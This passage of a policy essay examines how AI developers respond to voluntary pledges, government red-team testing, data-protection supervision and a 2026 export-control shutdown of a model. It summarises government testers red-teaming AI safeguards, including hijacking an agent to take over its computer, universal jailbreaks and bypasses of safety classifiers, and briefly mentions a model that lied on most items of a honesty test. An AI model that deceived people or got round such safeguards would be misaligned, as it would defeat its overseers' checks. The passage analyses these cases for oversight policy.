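If the regulator persuades all the careful firms and fines all the careless ones, its records will show that persuasion worked 90% of the time and fines only 60%, even though fines are no less effective than persuasion with careful firms and more effective with careless ones. Tit-for-tat increases this distortion, because firms reach the upper steps of the pyramid only after persuasion has failed.

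The bias can also go the other way, because inspectors visit dangerous workplaces more often, so a simple comparison may suggest that inspections cause accidents. Randomly assigned inspections avoid this problem but are rare. Gmeiner and Gmeiner instead compared inspected mines with similar ones that had fewer visits. They also checked their results against changes in the inspectorate's staffing, which affect how many inspections a mine gets but have little to do with its safety. Their estimate still applies mainly to mines whose inspections changed in those years.

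Researchers can make such corrections with thousands of mines, but not with a handful of frontier developers.

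## Scored pledges and codes: what AI developers did after signing

Researchers have checked what AI developers did after signing several sets of public promises to governments, although nobody has decades of inspection records on these companies. The researchers split each promise into indicators, which are narrow questions such as whether a company rewards outsiders who find flaws in its models. They then score every company on every indicator, using what the companies have published.

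A score shows whether a company gave public evidence of doing what it had promised, but not why the company did it. The score also doesn't show that anything changed unless someone had scored the company before it signed.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The promises included attacking their own models to find dangers (red-teaming) and guarding their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. The White House had no penalty for breaking these promises, but it announced that it would take "decisive action" itself. The companies also agreed to keep their promises until regulation covered the same issues, so a new law was a background threat.

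In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the promises into 30 indicators, using the White House's own words, and scored 16 companies on each, for 480 scores in total. A company scored 1 if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had kept that part of the promise, and 0 otherwise. Leaks and press reports didn't count.

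The average company scored 53%, or 16 of the 30 indicators, with a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points. OpenAI scored highest with 25, Anthropic had 24, and Apple had four.

| Promise | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | Eight companies made no such models |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 described capabilities, but only five published safety evaluations |
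| Research risks to society | 55% | Only two showed that they empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared it with government |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk listed |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company scored for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
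| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Most companies scored zero |

The high score for labelling is misleading, because companies that made no audio or images got the points automatically. Excluding the labelling promise, the overall average falls to about 47%. The study gives two different figures for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir zero in the text and 100% in the results table.

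Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. Vague promises caused much of the disagreement, since it is hard to say what a company must do to "protect children". Meta got the point for this promise because it works with child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The whole team settled the disputed scores by discussion, but a gap of one indicator, such as the one between OpenAI and Anthropic, means little.

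### Silent companies and old habits

The companies promised to report on their models, but they did not otherwise promise to publish evidence of what they were doing. A company that protects its model weights very well also has a good reason not to describe how. If, to use invented figures, 60% of companies protected their weights as promised and a third of those published the evidence, only 20% would score a point, which is close to the averages in the table. Half of the companies scoring zero would have kept their promise. Silence about safety evaluations is more damaging, because companies did promise to publish that information.

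High scores may reflect practices that companies adopted before they signed. Wang and colleagues supplemented their own reading with an automated search for anything a company had done since the beginning of 2023, so a practice that began in February could count towards a promise made in July. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, while the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the promises better. If so, the White House had mostly found the companies that needed the least persuading. The study can't test this because it scored only signatories.

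According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, many of the promises covered work that the companies were likely to do anyway. After Donald Trump won the election in November 2024, FedScoop asked all 16 companies whether they would keep them. Inflection and Scale AI said they would, Nvidia said its position hadn't changed, several others spoke only in general terms, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The scores stop three weeks before Trump took office, so they can't be used to test whether the companies kept their promises without whatever pressure the Biden White House had been exerting.

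The scored pledges date from an earlier period. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, though not the companies' promises, and in September 2026 his White House obtained a new voluntary accord from six firms. Some of what the companies had volunteered to do is now law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The index also shows how much a company's score depends on what it is asked. Wang and colleagues had given OpenAI full marks for sharing information, partly because it had an agreement with the US government's testing institute. In 2026 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body of serious incidents.

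### Safety frameworks after Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies. Four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks from its models would be intolerable and what it would do if a model came close to posing them. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" in extreme cases, a commitment quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

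Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models, names six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Of the other two, IBM had summarised its existing governance, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* counts all eight as failing to honour the commitment. The Future of Life Institute's evidence from June 2026 still showed no published framework for Mistral or Zhipu (now Z.ai).

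Changes after the Seoul summit are easier to trace than changes after the White House promises, because published frameworks have dates. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published a first version before the summit, so the promise made there can't have caused those. Most of the other nine came later, and the promise may well have prompted them. If so, a request with no penalty behind it had an effect. But this is weak evidence of persuasion, because the companies had made the promise in front of the world's press and would have been embarrassed to break it.

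The risk of embarrassment doesn't always make developers keep their pledges. At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, four developers agreed to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet done so, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The frameworks commit the companies to rather little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. Under most frameworks, the company "may consider" a pause or will act "as appropriate", and its executives make the final decision.

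Anthropic's 34% here is compatible with its 80% on the White House promises, because the 80% measures whether it did what some vaguely worded promises said, while the 34% measures how its written rules compare with those of much older industries. The standard behind the 34% is debatable because it comes from a risk-management scheme that one of the researchers helped propose. Still, a framework that combined the best existing text on each criterion would score 54%, so the developers could promise a good deal more than they do by borrowing from one another. On 16 of the criteria, the best text came from companies outside the five leading developers. Those smaller or less advanced companies may have found ambitious promises easier to write because nobody was pressing them to follow through.

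### Promises that developers rewrote

The best-known retreat is Anthropic's. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, the company said it would pause if a model became dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards than it had in place. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0, published in February 2026. The policy had reached version 3.4 by November 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

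Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for a watchdog called the Midas Project, reports different reasons for the change from two people at Anthropic. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". By that reasoning, a developer convinced of the danger may still not act if its rivals don't, so Anthropic could drop the pledge without thinking the danger any smaller.

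Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements. But if finding a danger means stopping work while rivals continue, everyone whose launch is at stake has a reason to doubt the finding. A government tester who brought evidence of a dangerous capability would face that reluctance as well as any honest disagreement about the science. A strict pledge to pause may therefore make it harder to persuade a developer that it is time to pause.

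Other developers changed their policies too. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares successive versions at two companies:

- In February 2025 xAI committed itself to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in an emergency. By August the commitment to outside testing had gone and the company said only that it "may notify" the police.
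- Google DeepMind had defined one danger level partly by a number, a model that could, for example, double the rate of AI progress seen in 2020–2024. The next version kept the idea but dropped the number. It also allowed the company to justify a release by comparing the added risk with that from competitors' models.

Although weaker in some respects, Google DeepMind's new version covered more dangers, including manipulation and models used only inside the company. A company may also weaken its document without changing what its staff do. Anthropic explained its change at length, unlike the other two companies. If Anthropic no longer intended to pause, deleting the pledge was more honest than leaving it in place, which would have been decoupling (stating a policy without following it).

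Developers can also keep a commitment's wording and dispute what it covers. According to Gallagher, xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, critics said its framework required safeguards against the model pursuing aims of its own. OpenAI called the wording "ambiguous" and said those safeguards were meant for models that could also work independently for long periods. No independent body could settle the question before the release.

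Making such promises legally enforceable can weaken them. SB 53 allows California to fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. Gallagher writes that just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, less detailed document to comply with it and kept its more detailed policy outside the law. Anthropic had publicly supported SB 53, so it probably didn't do this out of hostility to the law. Fining companies for breaking their own rules puts those with precise rules at the greatest risk of fines, so every developer has a reason to promise less unless the law also specifies what the rules must contain.

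### The EU code of practice

The EU tried to avoid this problem by writing the text with the developers. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, explains how a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts drafted it over about ten months, and the European Commission invited developers, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups to comment on successive drafts. The developers also had separate workshops with the drafters.

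On paper, this was deliberative argument on a very large scale. It hardly resembled the ten-member working party where Checkel found that people changed their minds, although the developers' workshops came closer. The drafts are also poor evidence of who persuaded whom. If a requirement became milder between drafts, a developer may have shown that it wouldn't work, or the drafters may have feared that the developer would refuse to sign. To tell these apart, a researcher would need confidential papers and interviews like those Checkel had in Strasbourg.

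The signatures are public. This is how nine developers stood in the Future of Life Institute's index, which also gives each an overall safety grade:

| Developer | EU code | Seoul commitments | Overall grade, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed, framework published | C+ |
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed, framework published | C |
| Google DeepMind | Signed | Signed, framework published | C |
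| Meta | Refused | Signed, framework published | D+ |
| Z.ai | No public position | Signed, no framework | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No public position | Not signed | D- |
| xAI | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed, framework published | F |
| DeepSeek | No public position | Not signed | F |
| Mistral | Signed | Signed, no framework | F |

The law explains much of the signing. The Act's duties and fines apply to a developer whether or not it signs, but following the code gives it a recognised way to show that it complies. A developer that refuses has to find another way and convince the EU AI Office that the alternative is adequate. A developer might therefore sign to reduce its legal work, even if it thought the safety chapter pointless.

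But developers facing the same law chose differently, which the threat of fines can't explain. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter but objected to the copyright rules. Both companies seem to have considered how particular clauses would affect them, which suggests that the details of the text matter even when the potential fines are large.

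All five leading American developers had signed the Seoul commitments, which nobody could enforce, but only three signed the whole EU code. Companies sign more readily when breaking a promise has few consequences, so many signatures on a voluntary pledge don't show that the government's arguments were good.

Outsiders also can't tell much about a company's safety work from whether it signed the code. Mistral signed and came last in the index, while Meta refused and came fourth. Seven experts graded the companies, mainly from public documents, and Mistral didn't answer the institute's survey. Signatories give their safety frameworks to the AI Office, which doesn't have to publish them, so Mistral may have a framework that the graders never saw. The AI Office is able to check whether it does.

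## Case reports of routine contact: government testers and the UK data regulator

Researchers who score pledges can use only what developers publish, but developers also show government testers and data protection officials unreleased safeguards or internal assessments. These talks can last months or years without an emergency forcing quick decisions. If argument alone can change what developers do, it should be able to in these talks. However, nearly everything public about them comes from the officials and companies that took part.

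### How testers get access

In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. These gave it access to the companies' new models before and after release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). NIST announced that the institute planned to suggest safety improvements to both companies and work closely with its British counterpart, AISI. AISI has its own agreements with the two companies, and all of these agreements are voluntary.

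How much a tester can find depends on how much access the developer gives. Someone who can only type questions into the finished product has to guess why an attack failed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes much deeper access for UK AISI's work on biological misuse. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal rules on what counts as misuse, and access to the reasoning of the AI models that monitor users' conversations. It also switched off particular defences so that the testers could examine one part of the system at a time, and stopped its software from banning their accounts.

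Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers, which are filters that try to detect and block attempts to get dangerous help from a model. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it also showed the testers the classifiers' scores for how suspicious each attempt looked. The testers could then use these scores to adjust their attacks.

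Before the testers had found anything, these developers had to trust them with material that would be very useful to an attacker or a competitor. Checkel's condition concerns a later kind of trust, whether the listener trusts the speaker's message. An institute that leaked a safeguard's design, or passed results to another department without warning, could lose the access that makes its advice worth having.

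Developers also benefit from the testing. Anthropic values the governments' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, which the testers apply to its products. A developer may therefore agree to testing because it wants the help, even if no official has changed the developer's mind about the danger.

Access has become much more common since April 2024, when most developers that had agreed to British testing had not yet provided a model. By August 2026 the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was saying that Britain had access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He was describing his own government's success, and access to a model does not necessarily include everything that OpenAI gave AISI.

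### From finding to repair

In July 2025, CAISI worked with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites and other software on a person's behalf. Early access helped the testers understand how the system was built, and they later attacked the released version. They found two new weaknesses that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

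At first the testers thought the weaknesses were useless to an attacker, because OpenAI's other defences would block an attack. They then found they could get past those defences by combining the software flaws with a method of hijacking the agent. The full attack worked about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses within one business day. The company doesn't say whether CAISI tested the fix.

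OpenAI and AISI worked in repeated rounds from May 2025 until after the release of GPT-5 in August. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked it again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI used AISI's findings to build special configurations for the next round. AISI mainly looked for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions.

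AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI says some led to engineering fixes, some to changes in how it enforced its policies, and some to more training for its classifiers. It does not say how long these took. Towards the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to beat the whole system, and set off many warnings while working out how. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

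AISI found the system increasingly hard to attack, which is better evidence of improvement than the number of repairs. Its testers knew the system better in August than in May, so it should have been easier to beat. But this is one team's experience, and another team might have tried something AISI hadn't thought of.

Both institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers before the company released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and they kept testing afterwards. At critical times they were in daily contact with the company. Anthropic publishes no count of findings and no repair times, but it describes the most substantial change in either company's account. One universal jailbreak exposed a class of weaknesses, so Anthropic restructured its safeguard instead of just blocking that attack. Because a redesign takes more work than a quick patch, it is a stronger sign that the engineers accepted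 what the testers had told them.

The two companies published their accounts on 12 September 2025. The AI Security Institute welcomed them that day, and NIST later cited them as describing concrete improvements that resulted from CAISI's work. Both agencies sent readers to the companies' websites for the details. The agencies' agreement lends the accounts some support, since the agencies knew what they had found and could have objected, but it adds little independent evidence about the repairs.

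### What a working attack can prove

The developer's engineers can run a working attack themselves, whereas a distrusted warning hardly moved p in the decision rule. CAISI's attack succeeded about half the time, so if attempts were independent, five would have a 97% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.5⁵). One success would show that the weakness exists, no matter who found it.

CAISI's own experts knew about both flaws but thought neither could be exploited, until they built an attack that used them. A letter stating their first opinion would have given OpenAI little reason to fix the flaws quickly.

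Showing that a safeguard can fail is not the same as showing that someone will be hurt, though. For a particular weakness, p is really two probabilities multiplied together:

p = (chance that the weakness exists) × (chance that it leads to harm, if it exists)

A successful demonstration raises the probability that a jailbreak works to 1, but may barely change the probability that it leads to serious harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer accepts that a jailbreak works but puts the chance of serious harm at 5%, because it expects its monitoring to catch almost anyone who uses it. With H at 20, as in the earlier example, the expected harm is 1. The developer will make a repair that costs 0.2 but won't postpone a launch at a cost of 4. To justify postponing, the testers would have to convince it that the chance of harm was above 20%, and running the attack again wouldn't help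 with that.

This fits what the companies report. Both describe repairs, but neither mentions postponing a release because of the testers' findings. OpenAI also argues, much like the invented developer, that its monitoring would probably detect a malicious user trying to develop such an attack and eventually get the account banned.

The companies might have made the repairs anyway. Software companies generally fix serious security flaws no matter who reports them, so once CAISI had found the flaws, its status as a government body may have made little difference. OpenAI also had other people looking for weaknesses, and testing of its biological safeguards took more than 5,000 hours over three campaigns. Someone else might eventually have found the same problems, but the institutes contributed by finding them before an attacker did.

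That counts as persuasion in the rationalist sense, even if nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic cared more about safety afterwards. All four of Checkel's conditions were present to some degree: AI agents were a new kind of product, the testers were specialists, the engineers exchanged results, and the exchanges were private. The cases therefore can't show which of the conditions mattered.

### The findings that developers don't fix

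Company announcements about successful partnerships are unlikely to mention disagreements. OpenAI says it "triaged" (sorted by importance) more than a dozen reports, but it gives results for only "some" of them. It may have fixed the others too, or decided that a few weren't worth fixing. Anthropic says that in September 2025 it was still using a recent universal jailbreak to improve its safeguards.

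A developer can decline to act on a finding by pointing out that the testers had advantages real attackers lack. OpenAI notes that real attackers couldn't see its monitor's reasoning or try repeatedly without being banned. It says this to explain how AISI found failures that others would struggle to find, but a developer could equally use the same point to justify leaving a weakness alone. Sometimes that would be reasonable, because a safeguard that fails only when two other safeguards are off may not be the most urgent problem.

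AISI and CAISI could publish the missing figures without helping attackers. A yearly table might show, for each developer, how many weaknesses the institutes reported, how many the developer repaired, how many repairs passed a retest and how many findings the developer disputed or left open. If developers repaired 95% of the problems that were cheap to fix and 20% of the expensive ones, that would suggest that evidence of a weakness is often not enough to persuade them when the repair is expensive. But a developer that expected to look bad might offer less access, which would be a problem because the institutes depend on developers' consent.

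### From a general warning to supervision

The UK's data regulator, the ICO, has tried both a general warning and individual supervision to influence how generative AI developers handle personal data. In January 2024 it began a consultation on how data protection law applies to generative AI and received more than 200 responses it considered good. In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people*, Almond (2024), the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, reported a "serious lack of transparency" about training data. He told developers to explain what personal information they had collected, and said the ICO would now focus on organisations "not doing enough".

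In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise 11 developers, chosen for how likely they were to be breaking the law, their share of the UK market and their use of riskier training data. The programme is more informative than most voluntary schemes because the developers hadn't volunteered and the ICO was looking for problems.

The ICO stopped dealing with xAI, one of the 11, through the programme after opening a formal investigation. On 8 October 2026 it published its report on the other ten: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO said all ten had "made, or committed to make" changes.

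The clearest account of what the ICO found is *ICO Secures Data Protection Improvements From Leading AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm TLT. Much of it concerns "legitimate interests", one of the legal grounds for using personal data without asking permission. A company relying on this ground has to say what it wants the data for, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and weigh this against the effect on the people concerned. It records its reasoning in a written assessment.

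| Subject | Weakness the ICO found | Developers' response | Made or promised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy information | Vague wording, spread over several documents | New or updated notices about model training | Made |
| Reasons for using the data | Unspecific purposes, little evidence of need | Revised written assessments | Promised |
| Safeguards for people's rights | Few detailed assessments | Evidence about how well training methods protect people | Promised |
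| Individuals' requests | Unclear instructions, blanket refusals by some developers | Stronger procedures | The ICO's announcement doesn't distinguish |

TLT gives an example of the vague wording, a statement that training data "may incidentally include personal data". A reader can't tell from this whether the developer has collected millions of people's details or a handful. According to National Law Review's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Compliance of Generative AI Foundation Model*, many developers didn't know well enough whether their training data contained personal data. That is unusual, because a developer normally knows far more about its models than a regulator does. An official can make some progress by asking a question that the company finds it can't answer.

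The ICO's announcement and TLT's summary don't give the number of developers that had finished each change. The phrase "made, or committed to make" would be accurate whether nine had published new notices and one had only promised to, or one had published them and nine had only promised to. The ICO says it is monitoring progress.

The completed changes are also the easiest ones. A company can publish a privacy notice without changing how it collects data or trains a model, so a notice allows decoupling. The promised evidence about safeguards would be more informative, because to produce it engineers would have to test, for example, whether a filter removes personal data before training.

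Even so, the sequence is mild evidence that specific criticism works. Almond had told the whole industry in December 2024 to be clearer about training data, but the ICO still found vague notices when it examined individual developers. Developers published new notices after officials discussed particular weaknesses with them. But supervision changed two things at once. Each company got more specific reasons, and each learned that the ICO was reading its documents. The second change raises q in the decision rule.

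The changes may have other causes. Most of these companies also operate in the EU, where data protection law is similar. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, confirmed that a model can retain personal data from its training. A developer that rewrote its notices to satisfy European regulators could have used much the same text in Britain.

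### Who persuaded whom

The changes look less impressive as concessions because the developers were mostly agreeing to obey the law. Biometric Update's *UK ICO gets 10 leading AI developers to commit* points out that existing law already covered the practices that worried the ICO. The article suggests a sceptic might ask what happens when a very large company ignores the law.

The gap between the law and the companies' methods is widest for sensitive data. UK law gives extra protection to "special category" data, such as information about someone's health, religion or sexual orientation. The ICO thinks developers probably process such data, intentionally or not, unless they can show otherwise. Hunton's *ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Challenges in AI* describes two legal conditions that might allow it: the person had clearly made the information public, or the work counts as scientific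 research. The ICO doubts that these conditions cover all the sensitive data in a training set. It recommends that developers avoid collecting any data that isn't covered, or filter it out.

If the ICO is right, some training may well be unlawful. But it accepts that current training methods make compliance technically difficult, and it has raised the question of where the law's limits should lie with the government. The developers may have given it good reasons. The ICO had already refined its position in two areas after the 2024 consultation, including the legal basis for using data collected from the web, so it was evidently willing to revise its views, as deliberative argument requires.

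The other explanation is that the ICO didn't want to order the largest AI companies to retrain their models. Its public position could be the same whether it was avoiding a conflict or had been persuaded by a good argument. Minutes of the supervision meetings would help to distinguish the two explanations, especially if they showed officials changing their view in response to a technical demonstration.

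Data protection is only partly a matter of safety. A clear privacy notice doesn't stop a model from helping someone make a weapon, for example, but the subjects overlap where a model can reveal what it learned in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* notes that training data collected from the internet may include passwords and API keys (codes that give software access to a service), which an attacker could extract and use to break into other systems. The ICO expects developers to check whether someone could extract personal data from a model or use the model to single out a person. This check is much more like AISI's work than like editing a privacy notice, and outsiders could repeat it.

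### The eleventh developer

When the ICO published its report, it was still investigating xAI and the company behind the social network X. The investigation concerns their use of personal data in connection with the Grok AI system, including Grok's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and video.

The ICO investigated xAI over a possible public harm, while it was asking the other ten companies about notices and assessments, so comparing them is not a fair test of persuasion against pressure. xAI may also have differed from the others before the programme began. The regulator's choice of method depends on what it thinks of the company, just as mine inspectors reason with careful firms and punish careless ones.

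Removing xAI from the programme also improves the ICO's reported result. The ICO started with 11 developers and reports changes or promises from all ten that remained. It discloses this in the notes to its announcement, but someone who read only the headline would think that every developer it approached had cooperated. A trial of a medical treatment would normally keep such a case in the total.

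The investigation may also have influenced the other developers, who could see that the ICO was prepared to use its formal powers against a company like theirs. If most of their changes came soon after the investigation opened, that would suggest they were responding to it. If they had already rewritten their notices by then, that would be better evidence that the discussions persuaded them. A dated list of the changes would show whether they came before or after the investigation opened.

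The ICO told developers it would keep working with those that engaged "constructively" and would intervene where companies exposed people to avoidable harm or went ahead without adequate safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine. This is close to the tit-for-tat strategy that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. It also means that all ten developers were talking to a regulator that had warned it might intervene.

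### The fine and the possible law

The ICO can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, which would be £2 billion for a hypothetical developer with a turnover of £50 billion. In September 2026, TikTok withdrew its appeals and accepted a £12.7 million fine that the ICO had imposed in 2023, which is less than 1% of that £2 billion. Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point* mentions recent fines for Reddit and MediaLab.AI. All three cases involved children's data, so they are weak evidence of how the ICO would act over model training. An order to stop using certain data could cost a developer far more than a fine if the developer had to retrain its model.

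Ministers have also been asking the ICO to help AI companies. In January 2026 the technology and business secretaries asked it to build on its earlier commitments to economic growth and publish a plan for "safe AI-powered innovation", according to the ICO (2026). A developer could infer from this that the ICO would be reluctant to use its strongest powers. The threat of enforcement behind the ICO's supervision was therefore real but probably modest. It could explain why a developer would make a cheap change, such as a new privacy notice, but not why it would agree to an expensive one.

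Only ministers can put a threat behind AISI's requests. Narayan told Reuters that Britain could introduce binding rules if the voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. He didn't commit to any particular law, and IBTimes UK reports that the government still preferred voluntary testing. In an October speech, he promised to legislate "wherever necessary" just after saying that he wanted Britain to be hard to attack using AI. The legislation described in Tech.eu's report of the speech would strengthen protection for services such as hospitals and utilities, but it wouldn't give AISI a right to test models.

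A possible law puts less pressure on an individual developer than it appears to, because it would also apply to developers that had cooperated. The pressure depends on how much that developer's refusal would increase the chance of the law. Suppose a law would cost a developer 10 units, and the developer thinks it is 30% likely if it cooperates with AISI and 35% likely if it refuses. Refusing therefore raises the expected cost from 3 units to 3.5. That increase might be enough to persuade the developer to make a quick repair, but not nearly enough to persuade it to delay a launch. Refusal would increase the chance of a law more for a company as prominent as OpenAI than for one that ministers rarely think about.

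Some developers might not regard a testing law as a penalty. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI asks for the US government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems and for a stronger CAISI. It also wants a single national system, whereas several American states have already passed their own laws. A company in that position could benefit from legislation, so threatening to legislate would achieve little.

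The dates are also evidence against the idea that ministers' threats prompted the 2025 repairs. Narayan's statements and the dispute over Anthropic's Fable 5, in which CAISI had a part, came about a year later. British ministers had mentioned binding rules before then, but a possible British law probably wasn't why OpenAI fixed a flaw within one business day of hearing about it from an American agency. The threat probably matters more when a developer decides whether to give testers access. Ministers would soon learn that a large company had refused AISI access, but they would probably never hear that it had left one weakness unrepaired.

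## Case report: the US government and Anthropic's Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 senior US officials wanted Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, a model it had released three days earlier. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the danger was minor. That evening the Commerce Department put the model under export controls, and Anthropic took it offline for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a safeguard and promised closer cooperation. The officials wanted an expensive decision within hours, whereas in routine testing officials and engineers had months to discuss mostly cheap repairs.

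### A bad relationship and an unfinished procedure

Anthropic had already fallen out with the Pentagon, which wanted to use the company's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which kept its models out of military work, and the company went to court.

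Relations improved in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into attacks. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could fix their own software before attackers had similar tools. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei that month.

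The programme itself then became a source of distrust. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that officials approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told the officials it had added about 50 more. They also cite the Washington Post's report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

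On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order on frontier models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The NSA's director would decide which models had cyber abilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

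Anthropic released Fable a week after the order, so the framework didn't exist yet. The order's clause against mandatory licensing covered only the section on frontier models, so the Commerce Department could still use whatever powers it had under export control law.

### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 came out on 9 June alongside Mythos 5. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards and was for the general public. The administration and the UK's AISI had reviewed it. A person close to Anthropic said the government had raised no objection, while the company claimed explicit approval.

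Everyone involved had reason to know the safeguards were imperfect. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that Anthropic's own documentation described AISI developing a jailbreak within hours. Anthropic had also said at launch that no model was likely to resist every bypass.

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found another bypass and told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the White House on Thursday 11 June. Herrera and Nolan's sources say he raised it on a call about something else and that officials referred him to Bessent. Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) instead cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said the administration had asked for feedback. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the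 White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Friday officials met at the White House and then held three calls with Amodei. Participants included Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Amodei thought there had been a misunderstanding. He said the bypass was narrow, not a universal jailbreak, and asked for more time and information. Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision", a senior White House official told Politico.

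Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern time. It required a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States, and warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, and many of its own staff were foreign. By about 10pm both models were offline. The US government had never before used such powers to restrict an AI model.

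### Where the accounts conflict

Most of the people describing the calls are anonymous, and all of them have a side to defend.

| Question | The administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | It said from the outset that it would do nothing (a source familiar with the administration's thinking) | It did not refuse to resolve the issue (a source close to the company) |
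| Did officials show it the evidence? | The NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and officials felt they had "proof" (a White House official) | Officials gave only verbal evidence, and the letter had no specific details (the company's statement) |
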